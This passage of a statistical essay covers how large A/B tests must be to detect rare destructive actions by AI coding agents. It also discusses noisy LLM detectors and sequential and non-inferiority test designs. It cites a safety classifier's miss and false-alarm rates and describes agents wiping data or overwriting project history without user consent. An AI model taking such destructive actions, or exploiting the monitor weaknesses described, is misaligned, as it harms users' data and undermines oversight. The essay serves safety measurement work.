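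Delay also hurts users if the new version is better in other ways, and Sigerson and colleagues count the better experience withheld from the control arm among the main drawbacks of long tests. A practice at LinkedIn would partly solve this problem. After a launch, the company sometimes keeps a small group, for example 5% of users, on the old version for more than a month. On a product with 100 million weekly sessions, such a group would have 5 million a week. Comparing this group with an equally large sample of the other users would reveal the doubling in about 4.7 weeks. By then the new version would have caused about 450 extra harms among the other 95% of users.

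### Where the exception ends

The argument fails for a product with enough sessions, and LinkedIn's usual routine would sometimes provide them. Running the test at 50% for a week on the product with 100 million weekly sessions puts 50 million sessions in each arm. A test of that size detects a rise from 1 to 2 per million about 98% of the time. But it detects a rise from 10 to 11 per million only 34% of the time, and a rise from 100 to 101 about 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

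Turning the formula around gives the highest base rate at which a test of a given size still has 80% power to detect one extra harm per million sessions:

| Traffic in the test | Two weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million sessions a day, all in the test | none | 2.4 per million |
| 100 million a week, 1% in each arm | none | 0.3 per million |
| 100 million a week, all in the test | 5.9 per million | 40 per million |
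| 100 million a day, 1% in each arm | 0.4 per million | 5 per million |
| 100 million a day, all in the test | 44 per million | 290 per million |

"None" means that the test is too small even if the current version never does the harm in question.

Plausible base rates for catastrophic losses go up to 10 per million. If the product with 100 million weekly sessions commits all its traffic, it can detect a rise of one per million across more than half of that range in two weeks, and across the whole range in three months. With 1% of traffic in each arm, it can't detect that rise anywhere in the range in two weeks, and can do so in only a very small part of it in three months. Base rates for serious but lesser damage start at about 10 per million and may reach 1,000. At 1,000 per million, even 100 million sessions a day for three months would be too few to detect one extra case per million.

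The share of traffic in the test therefore matters as much as the number of users. A company with 20 million users that puts 1% of them in each arm learns no more about rare harm in two weeks than a company with 400,000 users that splits them all evenly between two arms.

A rise is even harder to detect when the change affects only some sessions, as a new tool for one programming language would. At LinkedIn, 60% of tests affected fewer than a tenth of active users. If a new version behaves differently in a tenth of the 100 million weekly sessions, and adds one harm per million of those, only those 10 million sessions a week help detect the rise. A two-week test that includes all of them can detect it if the base rate is at most 0.14 per million, compared with 5.9 per million when the change affects every session.

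## Why the real requirement is larger

The running example's 23.5 million sessions per arm are enough only if sessions are independent, the company labels every session correctly, and it tests for only one kind of harm. Real tests rarely meet all three conditions. Correlated sessions and a long list of harms each roughly double the required sample in the examples below, and labelling errors can multiply it by more than 800.

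### Sessions that share a danger

Companies usually randomise users or whole customer organisations, since few people want an agent that changes version between sessions, but they then count sessions. One user's sessions share credentials, folders and habits, so they tend to be safe or dangerous together. Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster.

Suppose each cluster has m sessions and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation ρ. If a single outcome has variance v, the total over m independent sessions has variance m × v. Correlation adds ρ × v for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of sessions, which makes the variance

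m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. The required sample is proportional to the variance, so it grows by the same factor. A user with five sessions a week has 20 in a four-week test. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the running example needs 45.9 million sessions per arm. If the team stayed at 23.5 million, its chance of detecting the doubling would fall from 80% to 52%. If it also ignored the correlation in its analysis, it would raise a false alarm 16% of the time instead of 5%.

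Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. The standard formula gave a duration of one week with 10% of daily traffic, while the formula that allows for correlation gave four weeks. They also simulated a success rate of about 60% with an average of 20 sessions per user. The standard formula gave a sample size of 1,472 sessions, but the test needed 4,546, and with only 1,472 the false alarm rate was 26%. Those figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.1.

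Even a ρ of 0.05 is high for a harm as rare as the one in the running example. Once a user has suffered one destructive action, each of that user's other sessions would have about a 5% chance of another, 50,000 times the base rate. The design effect of 1.95 means that each harm comes with an average of 0.95 further harms to the same user. Repeats are probably less common than that, because most people would change something after the first loss.

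Medical data also suggest lower values of ρ for rare events. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network* cites an analysis by Pagel and colleagues of five trials whose clusters were whole communities. For maternal death, ρ ranged from 0 to 0.00051. But the clusters were large, averaging between 3,934 and 27,953 people, so at a ρ of 0.00051 the design effect would be 3 for the smallest average and 15 for the largest. Pagel and colleagues warned that such estimates are unreliable for rare outcomes.

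Clusters of agent sessions can also be large. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions an engineer who started 2,425 Claude Code sessions within months. When clusters differ in size, the m in the formula becomes the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen session belongs to. If 99 users have 20 sessions each and one has 2,425, that average is 1,344, although the average user has only 44 sessions. Even a ρ of 0.0005 then gives a design effect of 1.67.

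### Overdispersion

*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out that ρ depends on how common the outcome is, and that for counts statisticians instead use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the clusters' rates divided by their mean. The coefficient is easier to interpret for rare harm because it measures how much more dangerous some customers' systems are than others.

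Suppose a company's sessions would produce μ harms if it had the average rate, and the coefficient of variation is c. Its count then has the Poisson variance μ, plus c² × μ² because companies' rates differ. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are overdispersed. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers, the counts follow the negative binomial distribution, the usual model for overdispersed counts. Its variance is

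μ + c² × μ² = μ × (1 + c² × μ)

The factor in brackets plays the part of the design effect. With c = 3, which would mean that a minority of customers suffer most of the harm, the current version's base rate gives these values:

| Cluster | Expected harms | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| User with 20 sessions | 0.00002 | 1.0002 |
| Company with 10,000 sessions | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| Company with 100,000 sessions | 0.1 | 1.9 |
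| Company with 1 million sessions | 1 | 10 |

Differences between small users add little variance, because almost none of them will have even one harm. Large customers can add much more if each is assigned entirely to one arm. Splitting a customer's users between the arms exposes both versions to the same dangerous system, so most of the extra variance cancels out of the comparison.

A team can check its past logs for overdispersion by comparing the variance of harm counts per customer with their mean. This check is weak with only ten or so past cases, but it would reveal a customer that accounts for half of them.

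### A detector that makes mistakes

Somebody or something has to decide which sessions were harmful. At tens of millions of sessions, this detector will usually be a language model. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful sessions that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is p, the share of all sessions that it flags is

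q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation for models that grade other models' answers. In the running example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and one false positive per thousand harmless sessions flags about 1,000.9 sessions per million under the current version and 1,001.8 under the new one. The flagged rate rises by only 0.09% even though the harm has doubled.

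With 23.5 million sessions per arm, the detector would flag about 23,600 in each. The gap between the arms would average 21 flags, with a standard deviation of 217. Putting the two flagged rates into the sample-size formula gives

n = 7.85 × 0.0020027 / 0.000000899² ≈ 19 billion

sessions per arm. A product with 100 million sessions a week would need about seven and a half years.

Nearly all of that increase comes from the false positives. At 90% sensitivity, the requirement changes with f as follows:

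| False positives | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 26 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 45 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 220 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 billion |

Missed harms increase the required sample much less than false positives do. Without false positives, the required sample is 23.5 million divided by the detector's sensitivity, so a detector that misses half of all harms doubles the required sample.

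A real detector for agents has a higher false positive rate than the one in the example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they run. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If a session has 40 actions and errors are independent, a 0.4% rate per call would put a false alarm in about 15% of sessions. At the company of the engineer with 2,425 sessions, roughly 10% of the team's transcripts contained a blocked action, though some of those blocks must have been correct. With a false positive rate of 10% per session and 83% sensitivity, the running example would need about 2.7 trillion sessions per arm.

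The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic built the classifier to protect users, and a wrongly blocked action usually just needs to be retried. Its design still shows that reducing false positives can be worth missing more dangerous calls. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged calls, which cuts false positives to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In a test that counts rare dangerous calls, this trade would reduce the required sample about 18-fold.

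In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Any detector of destructive actions also has to determine whether the user consented.

### Correcting the rate, or checking the flags

If s and f are known, the formula for the flagged rate can be solved for the true rate:

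p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that uncorrected rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the detector in the example, the crossover is at a true rate of about 1%. When the true rate is one in a million, the flagged rate is a thousand times too high.

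The correction doesn't reduce the sample size the A/B test needs, however, because it subtracts the same false positive rate, f, from both arms and multiplies the difference between them and its noise by the same factor. It also requires a precise estimate of f. To estimate a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of one per million, people would have to check about a billion harmless sessions.

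If the detector flags nothing, there is no count to correct for missed events. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that judged conversations with transaction agents in production and caught only about 18% to 22% of the problem patterns. In one part of the data, it raised no flags even though there were problems. Low sensitivity also weakens the rule of three. If a million sessions produce no flags, a detector with 20% sensitivity raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 3 per million to 15 per million.

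An A/B test does not need the exact value of f as long as f is the same in both arms. But in the running example, a false positive rate that is 0.09% higher under the new version produces as many extra flags as the doubling of harm. A new version that takes slightly more actions per session, or writes longer commands, could easily cause that. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judges that favour one group and finds that uncorrected comparisons raise many false alarms. More sessions make this worse, because a difference caused only by the detector becomes more likely to reach statistical significance.

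The remedy is to have people check every flag. If they make no mistakes, this removes all false positives, and the only remaining error is the 10% of harms that were never flagged. The test then needs about 26 million sessions per arm. The reviewers would read about 52,000 flagged sessions to find about 71 real harms. At five minutes per session, that would take about 4,400 hours, more than two years of work for one person. This seems affordable compared with the cost of running the test's 52 million agent sessions.

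Reviewers make mistakes, though. If they wrongly confirm 1 in 100 of the false flags, the combined false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, and the required sample rises to 220 million sessions per arm. If two reviewers disagree, they could ask the affected user. Reviewers should also not know which arm a session came from.

### How Pinterest measures rare violations

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used model labels to measure rare events every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how its system estimates the share of views going to content that breaks a given rule.

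A random sample would contain few violations, so the system oversamples items that many people saw and that an existing safety model scores as risky. A language model then labels each sampled item according to the written policy. The system weights each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. This prevents the risk scores from biasing the estimate. In three policy areas, using the risk scores in sampling raised the share of violations in the sample 6-fold, 10.8-fold and 11.4-fold.

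Making this preference too strong widens the confidence interval. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, weighting by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights.

Dobi and colleagues give the change that the system can detect from one week to the next, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power:

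| Policy area | Labels per day | Detectable change, relative to the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Pinterest does not disclose the rates, but by the paper's approximation, this precision requires the equivalent of about 500 to 900 violations in each day's sample. A random sample of 100,000 agent sessions would contain an average of 0.1 destructive actions at the current version's rate, and an 11-fold improvement would raise that to about one. Weighted sampling saves labels when violations are plentiful and labels are expensive, but in the running example the harms are scarce, and even a company that labelled every session perfectly would need 23.5 million sessions per arm.

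The study's treatment of labelling errors applies better to A/B tests. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items are true violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detected violations false. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. They also distrust sudden rises, so when an alert goes off, the system relabels the same items and experts check those with the most influence on the estimate.

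*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion system that applies the idea to A/B tests. The system groups content by risk score and uses the labelled sample to estimate what share of each group belongs to the target category. It then estimates each arm's rate from the scores in its logs, without any new labelling. It covers about 100 tests a day. In one test, direct labelling gave rates of 3.83% and 3.67% in the two arms, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The score-based estimate was 4.2% lower in the treatment arm, in relative terms, and the difference was consistent enough from day to day to give p < 0.001.

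That second figure probably overstates the evidence because it treats each day as an independent trial. Each arm contains largely the same people every day, so a chance imbalance between the arms would persist. The method also relies on a given score meaning the same thing in both arms, which may not hold for agents. If a new version destroyed data in a way that was absent from the scoring model's training data, it would get low scores and look safe.

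### Twenty harms at once

A company will want to watch for other harms besides wiped databases, such as leaked passwords, unwanted purchases and messages sent to the wrong people. If it tests 20 independent categories at a false alarm rate of 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the false alarm rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With 20 categories, each test has a false alarm rate of 0.25%, and a gap must exceed 3.02 standard deviations instead of 1.96. The first factor in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to 14.9, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1.9, to about 45 million sessions per arm. In the conditional test, if the control arm has no harms, a significant result requires ten in the treatment arm instead of six.

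This assumes that each category has a base rate of 1 per million. If the 20 categories instead split that rate equally, each has a rate of 0.05 per million, and detecting a doubling in any one of them takes 20 times as many sessions, even before the Bonferroni correction. Dividing harms too finely therefore increases the required sample size far more than the correction does.

There is a good case for leaving out the correction. If the company applies it but can't collect more sessions, its chance of detecting a doubling in a given category falls from 80% to 41%. The company is then less likely to hold back a harmless new version, but more likely to release one that harms users. The EMEA, Europe's drug regulator, took this view in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), which calls adjustment "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when many tests are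 used to flag a drug's possible risks. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017) repeats the point and adds that a lack of proof of harm doesn't prove safety. The exemption covers only warnings, so a company that picks the one category out of 20 that improved and advertises its agent as safer should correct for the other 19.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026), from Spotify, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It considers a rule under which a company launches a change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail passes. A guardrail passes when the data show that it hasn't worsened by more than a set margin. Extra success metrics need a correction because they give a useless change more chances to launch, whereas extra guardrails only make launching harder. With 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails, the company should therefore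 divide the 5% significance level by 2, not by 12.

Requiring proof of safety in every category increases the number of sessions needed by more than the Bonferroni correction does. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, point out that if each of 10 independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them less than 11% of the time. With 20 guardrails, it would pass about 1% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing all 20 requires 99% power for each guardrail, which multiplies the sample by about 2.3.

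Schultzberg and colleagues do correct tests that look for a significant worsening, like the one in the running example, because each false alarm blocks a launch. Whether that is right for severe harm depends on what happens after an alarm. If 20 uncorrected tests could each stop a launch automatically, they would stop about 40% of harmless versions, and people would soon look for ways around them. If an alarm only makes someone read the few dozen sessions behind it, a false alarm takes a day or so of work. A missed doubling means 100 extra harms a week on the product with 100 million weekly sessions. For destructive actions, uncorrected tests followed by a careful reading of the cases seem better.

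### Combining the departures

| Departure from the simple model | Sessions per arm | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 million | 1 |
| 90% sensitivity, people check every flag | 26 million | 1.1 |
| 20 categories with Bonferroni correction | 45 million | 1.9 |
| 20 sessions per user, ρ = 0.05 | 46 million | 1.95 |
| 90% sensitivity, 1 false positive in 1,000, nobody checks | 19 billion | 830 |

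Unchecked false positives increase the required sample size more than anything else, so a team with a limited budget would do best to review flags before addressing correlation or the number of categories.

Multiplying the factors doesn't always give the right total. The Bonferroni factor can be multiplied with the others because it changes only the error rates in the formula. With an imperfect detector, however, the design effect depends on how the flags cluster, so the value for real harms can't simply be reused. More than 99.8% of unchecked flags are false. If the false flags fall on sessions independently, the clustering of real harms hardly affects the variance, and the design effect drops from 1.95 to about 1.001. But false flags may cluster more than harms do. For example, a user whose agent empties a temporary folder every night could set off the detector every time. If the flags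 had a ρ of 0.5, the design effect would be 10.5, and the test would need about 200 billion sessions per arm.

With checked flags, the adjustment is small. The detector misses a tenth of the harms in each cluster, so each detected harm comes with an average of 0.86 other detected harms instead of 0.95, and the design effect is 1.86. Together with the missed harms and the correction for 20 categories, this gives about 92 million sessions per arm, compared with 97 million from multiplying the factors directly. The product with 100 million weekly sessions could collect enough for both arms in 13 days. Reviewing the flags would be harder, since 20 detectors that each wrongly flag one session per thousand would produce about 3.7 million false flags.

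## Test designs that need fewer harms

A fixed-size test of the running example ends with about 47 destructive actions in the treatment arm, roughly 24 of which would not have happened under the current version. The plan allows only one analysis, at the end, so a team following it would continue even if the first 15 harms all affected users of the new version. Several designs let a company decide after fewer harms, but each has its own drawback.

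### Looser error rates and larger rises

A two-sided test also looks for a decrease in harm. A company that would launch a safer version anyway can test only for an increase, as long as it doesn't later advertise the new version as safer. It can also accept more false alarms:

| False alarm rate, one-sided | Power | Sessions per arm | Harms in treatment after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 18.5 million | 37 |
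| 10% | 80% | 13.5 million | 27 |
| 20% | 80% | 8.5 million | 17 |
| 20% | 95% | 18.5 million | 37 |

At 80% power, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% cuts the average number of extra harms from 18.5 to 8.5. That seems worth the additional false alarms if an alarm only leads someone to read the cases behind it, as with the uncorrected tests for many harms.

The last row swaps the usual error rates, allowing 20% false alarms and 5% misses. The usual 5% false alarms and 20% misses make sense for testing the colour of a button, where holding back a harmless version can be considered worse than missing a harmful one. The swapped rates seem better when the harm is a wiped database, and they require no more sessions because the formula adds the two z-values.

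A test designed to detect only large rises also needs fewer harms. If the new version raises the rate from 1 to 10 per million sessions, a test with a million sessions per arm will have about 11 harms, 10 of them in the treatment arm. With that many sessions, the one-sided conditional test detects the rise 84% of the time. The two-sided test detects it 75% of the time and needs about 1.1 million sessions per arm to reach 80%.

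With the same million sessions per arm, the test detects a fivefold rise only 31% of the time and a doubling 2% of the time. On the product with 100 million weekly sessions, a fivefold rise means 400 extra harms a week, so a version that passes could still do a lot of damage. A test this small is useful for catching gross faults, such as a broken permission check, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model's judgement has become slightly worse.

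### Fewer users on the new version

The company can also keep most users on the current version. If the treatment arm gets 10 million sessions and the control arm gets 990 million, the control arm measures the current version's harm rate almost exactly. At that rate, the treatment arm would have 10 harms on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the team reports an increase if the arm's count exceeds 10 + 1.96 × 3.2, or about 16. If the new version doubles the harm rate, the treatment arm averages 20 harms, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and its count exceeds 16 about 80% of the time.

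| Share of sessions in treatment | Treatment sessions | All sessions | Extra harms | Duration at 100 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.5 million | 47 million | 24 | 3.3 days |
| 25% | 14.6 million | 58 million | 15 | 4.1 days |
| 10% | 11.5 million | 115 million | 11 | 8 days |
| 1% | 10.1 million | 1 billion | 10 | 10 weeks |

These figures use the normal approximation. In the last row, the exact test needs about 12 million treatment sessions and 1.2 billion in all.

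Putting a quarter of sessions in the treatment arm seems to be the best tradeoff. It takes 24% more sessions than an even split but causes 38% fewer extra harms. Reducing the treatment share from 10% to 1% prevents only about one more harm and makes the test nine times as long.

Last year's logs cost nothing and may contain a billion sessions, but using them as a control arm gives up the random split. If customers have since given the agent more permissions, the base rate may have doubled for that reason alone, and the team would wrongly attribute the increase to the new version.

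### Following each harm as it arrives

Teams are often tempted to check the results before a test ends. In an ordinary test, checking for significance at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches raises the false alarm rate to about 19%. A sequential test sets its limits so that the team can check the results after every harm and still keep the false alarm rate at the intended level.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the classic version. Like the conditional test, it needs to know only which arm each harm falls in. With arms of equal size, the probability that this is the treatment arm is 1/2 if the versions are equally harmful and 2/3 if the harm has doubled. The team keeps a score, which starts at 1 and shows how much better the doubling explains the harms so far than equality does:

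- A harm in the treatment arm multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3.
- A harm in the control arm multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

The test ends with an alarm when the score reaches power/α, which is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for a one-sided false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. It ends in favour of the new version when the score falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Ten harms in a row in the treatment arm set off the alarm, and four in a row in the control arm end the test in favour of the new version.

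If the rate of harm has doubled, this test ends after about 34 harms on average. A fixed-size test with the same split and error rates needs about 54 harms, or 18 million sessions per arm. Each new harm raises the logarithm of the score by (2/3) × ln(4/3) + (1/3) × ln(2/3) = 0.0566 on average. When the test ends, the logarithm is ln(16) = 2.77 in 80% of tests and ln(0.21) = −1.56 in the other 20%, which averages 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.0566 gives the average of about 34 harms.

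| True rate ratio | Harms, fixed size | Harms, Wald's test | Extra harms, fixed size | Extra harms, Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 54 | 34 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 | 198 | 12 | 162 | 10 |

The last row matters most for users. A team that plans for a doubling but gets a tenfold rise would harm 162 extra people under a fixed plan. Wald's test stops after about 1.1 million sessions per arm, nearly as soon as a test designed for a tenfold rise, and would have continued if the rise had been smaller.

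The averages for Wald's test are slightly too low, because the score usually jumps a little past its limit. The number of harms needed also varies widely from test to test. When the rate of harm has doubled, about one test in five needs more than the 54 harms of the fixed design, so the company can't promise a date for the decision.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the versions are equal or differ by the stated amount. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, show that when both error rates are equal, its average saving over a fixed-size test is between 36% and 75%. The saving is 41% when both rates are 20%, 51% at 5% and 58% at 1%. With both at 20%, the test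 would need an average of about 5 million sessions per arm instead of the 8.5 million in the earlier table. For the unequal rates used here, their formulas give a saving of 38% if the harm has doubled and 57% if nothing has changed. When the error rates are very strict and very unequal, the saving under the less favourable hypothesis can shrink towards zero.

The test can be run on paper. In *Wald's graphical sequential inspection procedure*, Mount describes Wald's chart for comparing two manufacturing processes. The worker compares items in pairs, one from each process, and ignores pairs in which both succeed or both fail. For each remaining pair, the worker moves one step right on the chart, and also one step up if the item from process 1 succeeded. The test ends when the path crosses either of two parallel lines. Because it ignores tied pairs, the chart, like the conditional test, hardly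 depends on the base rate. Discarding these pairs loses some information, but Mount notes that the loss is tiny for rare events. With the agent, both sessions would be destructive in only two of every trillion pairs.

If the team sets the ratio too high, the test can miss smaller increases. With the score set for a tenfold rise, a harm in the control arm multiplies the score by 0.18, which is already below the lower limit. The team would then clear the new version whenever the first harm occurred in the control arm, which happens a third of the time even if the new version doubles the rate of harm.

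Clustered harms are a bigger problem here than in a fixed-size test, because ten wiped folders at one customer could trigger the alarm within an hour. Counting only the first harm per customer would prevent that. The delay before a harm is counted must also be the same in both arms. If reviewers take longer to confirm the new version's harms, the new version will look safer early on than it is.

### Sequential tests in software rollouts

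When Netflix releases software, it runs sequential canary tests, in which a small random group gets the new version while another keeps the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports two of these tests. In one, the new version had a bug that kept some videos from starting, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In the other, the new version made videos start more slowly, and the test detected the delay after 65 seconds. Both tests used a false alarm rate of 1%. The company's fixed-size tests would have needed 30 minutes or more, and developers had been running those repeatedly in the hope of catching problems early.

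Wald's test requires a ratio chosen in advance. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, remove that requirement by averaging the score over many possible splits between the arms. If every split gets equal weight, c harms in control and t in treatment give the score

2^(c + t) × c! × t! / (c + t + 1)!

and the test raises an alarm at 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%. If the versions are equally harmful, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The result doesn't depend on steady traffic either, because a busy Monday adds harms to both arms alike and leaves the expected split unchanged.

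This flexibility requires some additional harms. If the control arm has no harms, the score passes 20 only at the eighth harm, whereas the fixed-size conditional test needs six. The test needs about 11 harms on average to detect a tenfold rise. To detect a doubling, it needs roughly 80, compared with 71 in the fixed design. But it eventually detects any lasting difference, while the fixed design misses a doubling a fifth of the time.

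In one canary test at a streaming company, the method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. In a comparison of two sign-up pages, it would have identified the winner after about one week instead of nine.

The closest published case to harmful agents concerns calls to customer support. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, developed a method for counts of adverse events that gives continuously updated confidence intervals for each arm's total and for the difference between arms. A large streaming company uses it on all its active A/B tests. When rewritten code on Android devices made playback crash, the method detected the rise in support calls almost at once. Lindon and Kallus also show that evidence accumulates more slowly in a sequential test based on the normal approximation.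 By their formulas, it accumulates only 2% more slowly when the event rate doubles, but 14% more slowly when the rate rises tenfold.

These companies get answers within seconds because their events are so frequent. If the harm had doubled on the agent product, with its 100 million weekly sessions split evenly between two arms, the arms together would produce a destructive action about every 67 minutes. Wald's test would take 1.6 days on average to detect that doubling and about four hours to detect a tenfold rise. On a product with 10,000 sessions a day, detecting the doubling would take about six years, and detecting the tenfold rise would take about seven months.

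Some sequential methods also need many events before they work well. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) describes a test for medical trials that uses only data from patients who have had the event and reaches full strength after 80 of them. A trial sized in the usual way to detect a fall in risk from 10% to 5% would have only about 66 events, and the running example has only 71 harms. When harms are this scarce, a score with a sensible ratio fixed in advance is the better choice.

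A company can combine sequential testing with a gradual launch. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) pairs a sequential test of the metrics with a rule that sets how fast the new version spreads, based on the evidence and the company's tolerance for risk. If the test uses Wald's score, the multipliers must change at each step of the launch. When the new version has 1% of sessions, a harm in that arm multiplies the score by 1.98, and a harm in the control arm multiplies it by 0.99.

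### Proof that harm has not risen

All these tests assume that the new version is harmless until the data show otherwise. A company can instead launch only if the data show that any rise in harm is smaller than a set margin, as Spotify does with its guardrail metrics. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and some vaccine trials use it too.

Let δ be the margin. The null hypothesis, which the data must overturn, is now that the new version adds at least δ harms per session. The company launches if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rise lies below δ. If the new version is in fact no worse, it passes 80% of the time with about

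n = 6.18 × 2 × p0 / δ²

sessions per arm. With a base rate of 1 per million and a margin of 1 per million, n is 12.4 million. The requirement looks lower than the 18.5 million of the ordinary one-sided test, because two unchanged arms vary less than a pair in which one has doubled. Either test can use any number of sessions, though, and what differs is who benefits when there are too few. The table shows how often a version would launch, using the normal approximation, which is rough in the top row:

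| Sessions per arm | Doubled harm, test for a difference | Doubled harm, margin test | No change, test for a difference | No change, margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 64% | 5% | 95% | 47% |
| 12.4 million | 35% | 5% | 95% | 80% |
| 23.5 million | 12% | 5% | 95% | 96% |

A company that uses the test for a difference with little data launches most of its harmful versions, so a company that wanted to launch regardless could pass the test by keeping the experiment short. Under the margin test, a company with little data holds back many of its harmless versions, which gives it a reason to collect more.

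The margin test does not protect users from a rise smaller than the margin, and no finite test can prove that the rate has not risen at all. On the product with 100 million weekly sessions, a change that passes with a margin of 1 per million could still cause nearly 100 extra harms a week. Halving the margin quadruples the sessions needed, to about 49 million per arm, and a margin of 0.1 per million requires 1.2 billion per arm.

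Small permitted rises can also add up. Lindon and colleagues mention the concern that many minor regressions together could noticeably worsen Netflix's service. If ten successive versions of an agent each added 0.9 harms per million, the total rise would be nine times the margin, but most of it could pass in small steps. Comparing each new version with a fixed ceiling as well as its predecessor would prevent this.

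A team can run both kinds of test at once. The canary tests of Lindon and colleagues stop with an alarm as soon as they find a worsening, and stop in favour of the new version once they can rule out a worsening as large as a tolerance set by the developer. The second rule also limits how long a test can run.

The general method behind those canary tests would be impractical for rare harms. It makes no assumption about how a metric is distributed, so it doesn't take advantage of the small variance of rare events. If each session were labeled harmful or not, the paper's fixed-size formula would require about 35 trillion sessions per arm for a tolerance of one per million. For counts of errors, Lindon and colleagues instead compare the times between events, and they warn that this takes longer when events are scarce.

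### Weighing harm against delay

An error rate of 5% is a convention that doesn't account for how bad a wiped database is. A Bayesian decision rule instead weighs how bad each possible mistake would be. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* sets out the standard version, which has two possible states of the world, a prior probability for each, a loss for each wrong decision and a penalty for each further observation. The best rule is to keep observing while the updated probability of one state lies between two limits, and to decide once it crosses either.

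Suppose a company with 100 million weekly sessions would take ten weeks after launch to notice that harm had doubled. Launching a version that doubles harm would then cause 1,000 extra harms. Suppose the company also considers holding back a harmless version as bad as 250 harms, because users would lose its improvements. If it must decide now and π is the probability that the version doubles harm, it should launch when π × 1,000 is less than (1 − π) × 250, or when π is below 20%.

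The company finds π by multiplying the prior odds of a doubling by Wald's score. The results for three priors are:

| Harms in treatment and control | Score | π with prior of 5% | π with prior of 20% | π with prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 1.7 | 8% | 29% | 62% |
| 11 and 12 | 0.18 | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 24 and 10 | 17 | 48% | 81% | 95% |

With 11 harms against 12, the company should launch under any of the three priors, and with 24 against 10 it should hold the version back under any of them. With 6 against 3, a company with a 5% prior would launch, but one with a 20% prior would not.

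That middle case shows the usual objection to the method, which is that the prior determines the answer. A company that wants to launch also has an incentive to choose a low prior. Most companies can't use past releases to check the prior, because they have never run a test large enough to detect whether an earlier release doubled the rate of such a rare harm.

A team that avoids using a prior still makes the same judgement. QuantEcon shows that the Bayesian rule is Wald's test with limits that depend on the prior odds, the two losses and the penalty for waiting. Conversely, Wald and Wolfowitz showed that every test of Wald's type is the best Bayesian rule for some choice of losses and waiting penalty. A team that picks 5% significance and 80% power out of habit has therefore made such a choice without examining it. Stating the 1,000 and the 250 openly at least lets others dispute them.

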